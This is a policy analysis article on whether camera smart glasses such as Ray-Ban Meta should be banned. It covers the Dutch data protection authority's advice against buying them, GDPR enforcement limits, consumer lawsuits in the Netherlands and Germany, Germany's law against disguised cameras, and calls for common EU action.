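Many wearers probably don't know that they could be legally responsible for what they film. The German consumer federation vzbv argues that sellers should tell them. In November 2026 it asked the Kammergericht, Berlin's higher regional court, for an injunction against the Luxottica Group, which makes and sells the Ray-Ban glasses (Wagener, 2026, *Ray-Ban Meta*).

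According to the German technology site ComputerBase, vzbv says the online shop does not sufficiently inform customers before they buy about the data protection duties that can come with using the glasses. vzbv also says the glasses make it almost impossible to inform bystanders in public, although breaches can lead to fines.

The proceedings against Meta concern its advertising and the design of the glasses. vzbv objects that the advertisements suggest people can use the functions in everyday life without difficulty, and that the small white light does not reliably alert bystanders. The headline of vzbv's press release says it is suing both companies, but the German newspaper taz reported a day later that the suit against Meta was only planned. Neither company had given vzbv a formal undertaking to stop after it warned them.

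Luxottica could respond that most buyers film their families and holidays, which the household exemption usually covers, and that authorities rarely fine private people. The court may then have to consider how often ordinary use makes a buyer a controller, which the AP left open. A German ruling would not bind Dutch courts, but it would be one of the first to address this question for camera glasses.

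If vzbv wins, the online shop will probably have to warn customers before they pay. Some may decide not to buy the glasses, and others may take more care when they film, but the influencer on the beach would presumably ignore the warning.

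## Why the authority advised against buying and did not seek a ban

Complaints and lawsuits deal with one wearer at a time, so critics of the glasses would rather stop their sale. In November 2026, the AP advised consumers against buying the glasses but did not ask anyone to take them off the market.

### The AP's reasons

The AP advised against buying the glasses because it considers them unsafe for users and bystanders at present, according to its press release published by Leudal.nieuws.nl. Vice-chair Monique Verdier said that people have to be able to trust AI, and that trust in the tested glasses is not justified now.

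The AP also sees legitimate uses for the glasses, such as helping people with poor sight or low literacy, and others who need help understanding their surroundings. *Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium of the G7 privacy authorities' approaches, gives the more specific example of augmented-reality glasses that can alert people to hazards if they have lost their peripheral vision.

Verdier also said that simply banning everything gives "some room at first, but we cannot keep that up". In her view, society has to learn to live with risky AI products, which takes awareness, resilience and a sense of ethics.

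Only this last argument, Verdier's, explains why the AP did not ask for a ban. An authority that considers a product unsafe could also want it withdrawn, and the legitimate uses support an exception for the people who need them more than they support general sale. Verdier's argument is not very strong, because the AP's critics wanted to ban one kind of product, not everything.

Her point is stronger if she meant that new AI products will keep coming. Netkwesties names Google, Samsung and Snap as suppliers besides Meta, and expects Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Xiaomi to challenge the American ones soon. A ban on one model would quickly be out of date, but lawmakers can ban a type of device, whoever makes it, as Germany has done for certain disguised cameras. Awareness campaigns may help a tourist who has never thought about the rules, but they are unlikely to stop the influencer who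 deliberately films women in secret on the beach at Scheveningen.

The AP asked vendors for a better recording light, clearer information for users, and AI that is reliable enough where health or safety is at stake. It also wanted them to secure their products properly and show that they comply with European law, including the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It asked Dutch and European politicians to consider its findings in further policy on the glasses, but did not tell them which policy to choose.

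### What the AP can order under the GDPR

The limits of the AP's powers may partly explain why it advised against buying the glasses and did not seek a ban. This is an inference from the law, and the AP did not say that it lacked the power to ban them.

Article 58 of the GDPR allows an authority to limit or ban processing. Security Management's *Cameratoezicht wie waakt over de privacy* lists this *verwerkingsverbod* (processing ban) among the AP's sanctions. The AP can impose it on a controller or processor, but an optician who sells the glasses is neither, at least when the buyer later films people. The GDPR also gives the AP little power over a manufacturer that never handles the data. Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their systems, whereas under recital 78 producers should merely be encouraged to do so.

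A ban on processing data can have nearly the same effect as a ban on sales. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about a month. Meta's glasses need the company's app for setup, so an order that shut down the app would make new pairs almost useless.

The AP would struggle to justify such a broad order, though, because much of what the app does, such as storing the wearer's settings, is lawful. It could more easily forbid a vendor from training AI on pictures of strangers. That would protect the woman and the boy at the tram stop from one use of their image, but the camera would still work, so the influencer could go on filming women and posting the videos from his phone.

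The AP also cannot decide alone in Meta's case. Under Article 56, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border processing. For Meta, that is the Irish authority. The AP can ask the Irish authority to investigate, and it can comment on or object to that authority's draft decisions. If the AP objects, the EDPB may have to settle the dispute.

Article 66 contains an exception for urgent cases. An authority can take provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months if it considers them urgently necessary to protect people's rights. It can then ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision.

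Two earlier attempts by national authorities to restrict Meta's use of personal data had different results. In July 2023, Norway's authority temporarily banned Meta from showing people in Norway advertisements based on tracking their behaviour, unless they had consented. That October, the EDPB instructed the Irish authority to impose a ban across the European Economic Area. In 2021, Hamburg's authority had tried to stop Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data, but the EDPB was not convinced that the case was urgent and declined to order final measures.

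The AP would face the same test with the glasses. According to *Gluurbril* ("peeping glasses"), a Bits of Freedom campaign page named after their Dutch nickname, Meta's AI glasses reached Dutch shops in 2025 and sales tripled that year. This growth is a reason to act quickly, but Meta would ask why the matter had become urgent after the glasses had been on sale for more than a year. The AP would also need evidence about Meta's own processing, and it did not say in its published study whether any of the six models came from Meta.

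The lead-authority rule does not apply to vendors without an establishment in the EU, so the AP could act against a small Chinese brand without waiting for the Irish regulator. But it would have few means of collecting a fine.

Formal sanctions are also rare. Security Management reports that in 2024 the AP imposed six fines, four orders with a penalty and seven reprimands, and that it fines only for serious breaches. The AP can issue a public warning without investigating a particular company or getting the Irish regulator's agreement. Article 58 allows authorities to issue opinions to the public as well as to parliament and the government. The AP could therefore address all the brands at once and publish within weeks of its tests, although no vendor has to act on the warning.

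### Who can take a product off the market

Other authorities can order companies to withdraw products. The table gives the main ones for camera glasses.

| Authority | Main rules | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| AP | GDPR | Ban unlawful processing, but not the sale of a device |
| Irish data protection authority | GDPR | Lead cross-border cases against Meta |
| RDI, the Dutch digital infrastructure inspectorate | Radio Equipment Directive | Have insecure connected devices withdrawn |
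| NVWA, the Dutch food and product safety authority | General Product Safety Regulation | Have dangerous consumer products withdrawn or recalled |
| European Commission's AI Office | AI Act | Supervise assistants whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model |

The glasses count as radio equipment because they use Bluetooth. Since August 2025, wearable devices have had to meet security requirements under the Radio Equipment Directive. The AP found that strangers nearby could connect to several pairs without login details, which the RDI should probably investigate. But the directive's privacy requirement protects "the user and the subscriber". If a stranger downloads a wearer's videos, the requirement covers the wearer but does little for the people filmed.

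General product safety law has a similar gap. It protects consumers' health and safety, and authorities have to consider a product's learning and predictive functions when they assess its safety. Glasses might be dangerous under this law if their assistant falsely says an ambulance is coming, but probably not because they have a hidden camera that works properly, however much it upsets bystanders.

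These authorities could therefore act on many of the faults the AP reported in November, but could do little about the filming it had called prohibited in September. If the vendors fix the security and the medical advice, much of the product-safety case for withdrawing the glasses will be gone, but wearers will still be able to film people secretly.

The AI Act does not fill the gap either. Hart van Nederland describes the AP as the government's supervisor for privacy and AI, but that description does not establish that the AP can remove an unsafe AI product from the shops. *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), advised the government on how to organise Dutch supervision of the AI Act. It did not give the AP any powers, since those have to come from legislation.

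The AI Act has no rule against filming strangers, though it does prohibit building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV. An assistant that answers everyday questions is probably not a high-risk system under the Act, but one that identifies passers-by might be. Under Article 75, the AI Office also supervises an assistant if the same company developed both it and the general-purpose model behind it, as Meta seems to have done.

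The AP could have passed its findings to the product authorities, the RDI and the NVWA, and may have done so without announcing it. The press release mentions neither agency. If the AP considered the glasses unsafe enough to warn every consumer in the country, publicly asking those agencies to examine them would have been a fairly modest next step.

### The campaign to stop the sale

The Consumentenbond called for a ban two months before the AP published its tests. The Consumentenbond's September research found that Ray-Ban Meta glasses kept recording with a sticker over the light, and that such stickers are for sale. According to IO+, bystanders may also be too far away to see the light when the camera can still take usable, high-quality pictures of them. A brighter light would help only if people could see it from any distance at which the camera can take a recognisable picture of them.

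The Consumentenbond asked the European Commission for strict measures to restrict the sale of the glasses "in their current form". A European measure makes sense because EU law generally prevents a country from keeping out goods sold lawfully elsewhere in the EU, unless the country has a good reason and the restriction is proportionate. Buyers could also easily get around a Dutch ban by ordering from a Belgian shop.

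The Consumentenbond (2026) then sued in the Dutch courts because, it said, Meta had refused to change the glasses, which in its view violate privacy law. Two foundations, Offlimits and The Firewall, had made their own demands on 29 September. According to The Firewall, they wanted Meta and EssilorLuxottica to withdraw the glasses for as long as people can film secretly with them, and they wanted Meta to stop processing recordings of people who had not explicitly consented.

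Nieuws.nl's *Meta-bril voor de rechter* (2026) reported that the three organisations asked for a court date in October. Meta opposed a ban at the hearing on 26 November, according to NPO Radio 1's *Rechter beslist over verbod op Meta-bril* (2026). Soares reports that the claimants also want changes to glasses that people already own. A sales ban alone would leave those glasses unchanged.

A civil judge may be able to stop sales of the glasses even though the AP cannot, because Dutch courts can order a company to stop conduct that is unlawful towards others. Claimants would have to show that selling the glasses is itself unlawful, not just that some buyers misuse them. The AP's finding that most of the pairs it tested kept recording with the light covered could help them argue that misuse is easy to foresee. Meta can reply that the AP did not say which companies' glasses it tested, although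 the Consumentenbond's own sticker test did identify the maker.

Offlimits, which supports victims of online abuse, says it is helping hundreds of women who were filmed without consent (Quell, 2026, *Hans Anders to stop selling camera glasses over privacy concerns*). Many of them have seen the images online or in social media groups. The figure does not separate women filmed with glasses from those filmed with phones or other hidden cameras, but it suggests that complaints to the AP reveal only a small part of covert filming.

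After demands from privacy advocates, the optician chain Hans Anders agreed in October to stop selling Meta's glasses. According to Soares, this applies to its Dutch and Belgian stores. No authority had ordered it to stop, and the AP had not yet published its buying advice. Public pressure can evidently work on a chain that sells many other products and has a reputation to protect, but an anonymous web shop has much less to lose by ignoring it.

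Bits of Freedom wants the glasses off the market and sharply criticized the AP's advice the day it appeared. The group wrote that people can go to the Consumentenbond or the technology site Tweakers for product reviews, and that the AP's one clear task is to protect citizens by enforcing privacy law. It said it had urged the AP in 2025 to act before the glasses became normal.

The group describes the AP's job too narrowly. Article 57 of the GDPR also requires authorities to make the public aware of the risks of processing, and a consumer warning does that. But the group's complaint about enforcement is fair. The AP called filming others "almost always prohibited" in September, and in November it did not announce an investigation of a vendor, a request to Ireland or use of the urgency procedure.

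The AP and the claimants in Amsterdam otherwise hold similar positions. The claimants want vendors to stop selling the glasses for as long as people can film secretly with them, and the AP advises consumers not to buy them for now. Both positions could change if vendors fixed the design. The AP's approach, however, relies on millions of consumers hearing its advice and following it.

### The Dutch government's reasons for waiting

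The government argued against a ban before both the court case and the AP's tests. On 24 September, justice state secretary Claudia van Bruggen answered the questions that the Christian Democrat MPs Zwinkels and Straatman had asked on 6 August (Van Bruggen, 2026, *Antwoord op vragen van de leden Zwinkels en Straatman over camerabrillen*). She also answered on behalf of her colleague at economic affairs.

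In a passage quoted by Netkwesties, Van Bruggen called a full or partial ban on wearing camera glasses in public spaces a drastic measure, possible only if no less severe alternatives exist. She did not consider use of the glasses "intrinsically undesirable" and thought it more important to oppose unwanted use. She preferred to wait for the EDPB's findings before starting her own investigation.

This answer concerned wearing the glasses, as Zwinkels and Straatman had asked about that, so it does not show that the government rejects a sales ban. Under a ban on wearing them, a blind man who uses his glasses to cross the road would break the law, and the police would have to check people's faces for cameras. A sales ban would apply to companies, and he could keep the pair he has but not replace it when it broke.

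Van Bruggen's test of milder means is still relevant to a sales ban, which also has to be proportionate. Lawmakers could instead require a light that people notice, a sound, or frames that look clearly different from ordinary glasses, and they could ban the stickers that cover the light. A total sales ban would be hard to defend if these measures stopped most covert filming, but easier to defend if wearers kept finding ways around them, as they have with the current lights.

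The MPs had also asked whether the law could, short of a ban, require wearers to take off the glasses or switch off recording if someone nearby says they do not want to be recorded. Such a rule could help people in a café or at a dinner party, but only if they noticed the glasses. They also could not easily check whether the wearer had switched off the camera.

The government was waiting for the EDPB, which soon responded. According to Netkwesties, the board began looking in the summer at ways to limit or even ban the use of the glasses. Its October statement focused on better signals and vendors' own duties. Nieuws.nl's *EU-privacywaakhond bezorgd om slimme brillen van Meta* (2026) reports that the board also wanted to raise awareness now that more places sell the glasses. The statement gave the government reasons to demand a better design, but little support for a ban.

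Some politicians have since gone further. On 9 November, the MP Zwinkels proposed a motion (*Motie van het lid Zwinkels*, 2026) arguing that protection against covert filming cannot be left to individual citizens and is also the responsibility of manufacturers. She asked the government to examine at European level whether extra product requirements or bans could help, and to include the German approach.

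Bits of Freedom wrote ten days later that a majority of the Tweede Kamer wants the glasses gone. That may be the mood, but Zwinkels' motion does not go that far. It calls for an investigation, covers stalking software as well as camera glasses, and presents product requirements as an alternative to a ban.

Hartholt (2026), in *Utrecht onderzoekt verbod op gluurbrillen, VNG zag eerder geen noodzaak*, reports that the city of Utrecht is studying a ban on camera glasses in municipal buildings and a by-law against covert filming, without waiting for national rules. The association of Dutch municipalities (VNG) had previously seen no need for specific rules. A ban in municipal buildings should be fairly easy, since the city can set house rules there. A by-law for the street would probably need a better justification than the privacy of passers-by, because of the objection that Pels Rijcken and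 Highberg raised about doorbell cameras.

### Germany's law against disguised cameras

Germany has a product ban that could cover camera glasses without new legislation. Section 8 of the TDDDG, its law on data protection in telecommunications and digital services, prohibits certain telecommunications equipment that looks like another object or is disguised as an everyday item. The equipment must be both particularly suited to and intended for recording people's private conversations or images without their noticing. The ban covers making, selling, importing and owning it.

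In 2017, the Bundesnetzagentur, the German federal network regulator, used an earlier version of this rule against My Friend Cayla, a talking doll with a microphone and a Bluetooth connection. It treated the doll as a concealed listening device, had it taken off the market and told parents to destroy it. The regulator did not have to show that a particular family had used the doll to spy on a child. A law of this kind avoids most of the AP's difficulties with wearers, because a regulator does not need to know who filmed whom or whether the household exemption applies.

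Camera glasses seem to meet part of the definition easily, since manufacturers design them to look like ordinary glasses. The main dispute is whether they record unnoticed and whether the vendor intends them to. The Bundesnetzagentur holds that a recording light keeps the glasses legal. A vendor can also argue that it sells them for holiday videos and phone calls, not for spying.

HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of digital violence, disagrees. It argues that selling the Ray-Ban Meta glasses violates the TDDDG and is therefore a crime. In its press release of 8 August, *Big Brother is watching* (2026), it announced a criminal complaint against the management of Meta's Irish subsidiary, Ray-Ban and Oakley. The complaint, filed with the cybercrime office of the Frankfurt prosecutors, also covers the retailers Fielmann, Apollo-Optik, Mister Spex and MediaMarkt. HateAid hopes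 for a landmark ruling.

HateAid has some evidence that the light does not effectively alert people to recording. Soares cites a HateAid study in which 61 percent of adults did not recognise the LED as a recording signal, and 65 percent could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. HateAid is campaigning for a ban, so its figures should be treated with some caution, but they are consistent with the tests by the AP and Hamburg's authority. If the glasses are legal only because of the light, the regulator should want to know whether people notice and understand it.

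HateAid may have more trouble showing that the glasses are intended for covert recording. A dim light is evidence of poor design, and perhaps of indifference, but it doesn't prove that Meta wants its customers to film people secretly. Criminal courts also have to read the definition strictly. According to Zwinkels and Straatman, Hamburg's data protection authority said only that the glasses might count as recording equipment hidden in everyday objects, and so could be illegal.

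The Bundesrat, the chamber in which Germany's state governments sit, has asked for a wider ban. This suggests doubts about whether the present law covers glasses with a recording light. It might also mean that the states want to end the uncertainty without waiting years for a court ruling. Soares reports that Hamburg's state parliament adopted a motion calling for a ban on the glasses on public transport and in swimming pools, which would restrict where people can use them but not whether they can buy them.

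HateAid wants a German sales ban on the current Ray-Ban Meta glasses, but its wider demands would allow smart glasses with safeguards. It wants vendors to make the glasses clearly recognisable, for instance by marking the cameras with a colour, and secure against tampering. It also wants limits on recording like those for dashcams and body cameras. A blind buyer could still get glasses that meet these conditions. Some people might not want to wear them, but not wanting others to recognise the camera is not a strong argument for the product.

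The German approach weakens Verdier's claim that bans are impossible to sustain. The disguised-device rule has stayed in force through many changes in technology because it describes what a device looks like and does, without naming a product. The drawback of such general wording is that the regulator and HateAid can read the same rule and reach opposite conclusions about the best-selling model.

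### The call by five EU countries

The governments of Belgium, France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands want the EU to take a common line on smart glasses, according to Soares. They are concerned about facial recognition, gaps in the protection of bystanders and new forms of gender violence. The Dutch government is going further than in its September answer, when it wanted to wait for the EDPB. But the five governments are not calling for a ban, and they could still disagree about what the common line should be.

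European Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen responded cautiously at a meeting of EU ministers around the start of December. She acknowledged the need for safeguards and said that the benefits for medicine and people with disabilities do not exempt the glasses from EU law, but she also expressed confidence in the existing rules.

Her confidence is justified for some of the problems, since the GDPR already covers a vendor that trains AI on strangers' faces, and product law covers glasses that outsiders can hack. It seems less justified for covert filming by private individuals. The GDPR may not apply to clips they keep, authorities can rarely identify people who share clips anonymously, and the product rules do little for bystanders. A common position would add little to current law unless it dealt with these cases.

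### Whether the AP's position is consistent

It may seem odd that the AP leaves the glasses on sale if filming others with them is almost always prohibited. Bits of Freedom makes this point by comparing the AP's September statement with its November advice.

The AP can partly answer this by separating the product from one of its uses. Wearers also make phone calls, listen to music, film their own families and ask the assistant to read a menu. The AP never said that filming strangers is the main purpose of the glasses. In November, it advised against buying them mainly because it considered them unsafe, rather than because of the prohibition.

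The law often allows companies to sell things that many customers will use illegally. Dealers in the Netherlands sell cars that can go well over 180 kilometres an hour, although the highest speed limit is 130. Few people think this is inconsistent, because the police can measure a driver's speed and identify the car by its number plate, so the government can punish the driver without banning the car.

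Unlike cars, camera glasses have no number plate, and the AP found that people can hardly see when most of the tested glasses are recording. The AP has also admitted that it cannot check every doorbell camera, even though those stay in one place. Its position that the glasses may be sold but not misused is legally consistent, but it works in practice only if someone can catch a reasonable share of the misuse, and there is little sign that anyone can.

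The AP's decision not to seek a ban would be easier to defend if it acknowledged that the household exemption probably covers a short street video that the wearer keeps at home. The glasses would then have a common, lawful use as a camera, and leaving them on sale would seem much less strange. If the AP insists that nearly all filming of strangers is illegal, even for a private album, it has to explain why shops may sell a device that people can hardly use on a busy street without breaking the law.

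The legitimate uses don't fully settle whether to ban the glasses either. A blind woman may need them to read signs, but her need doesn't justify selling the same pair to a man who wants to film on the beach. Lawmakers could exempt people with disabilities from a ban, but the glasses are relatively cheap partly because they sell to a mass market, and a smaller specialised market would probably raise the price. People with low literacy would also have to prove that they need help reading, which many would find humiliating.

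Allowing the sale of only better-designed glasses would fit the AP's findings more closely than a total ban or advice to consumers. The glasses would need a camera that people recognise, a signal they notice, and software that stops recording when someone blocks the signal. Blind people could still buy them, and someone who wants to film secretly would have less reason to. Only lawmakers can make all these requirements a general condition of sale.

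Such a rule would make secret filming harder, but it would not give a wearer a legal basis for posting a video of a crowded beach.
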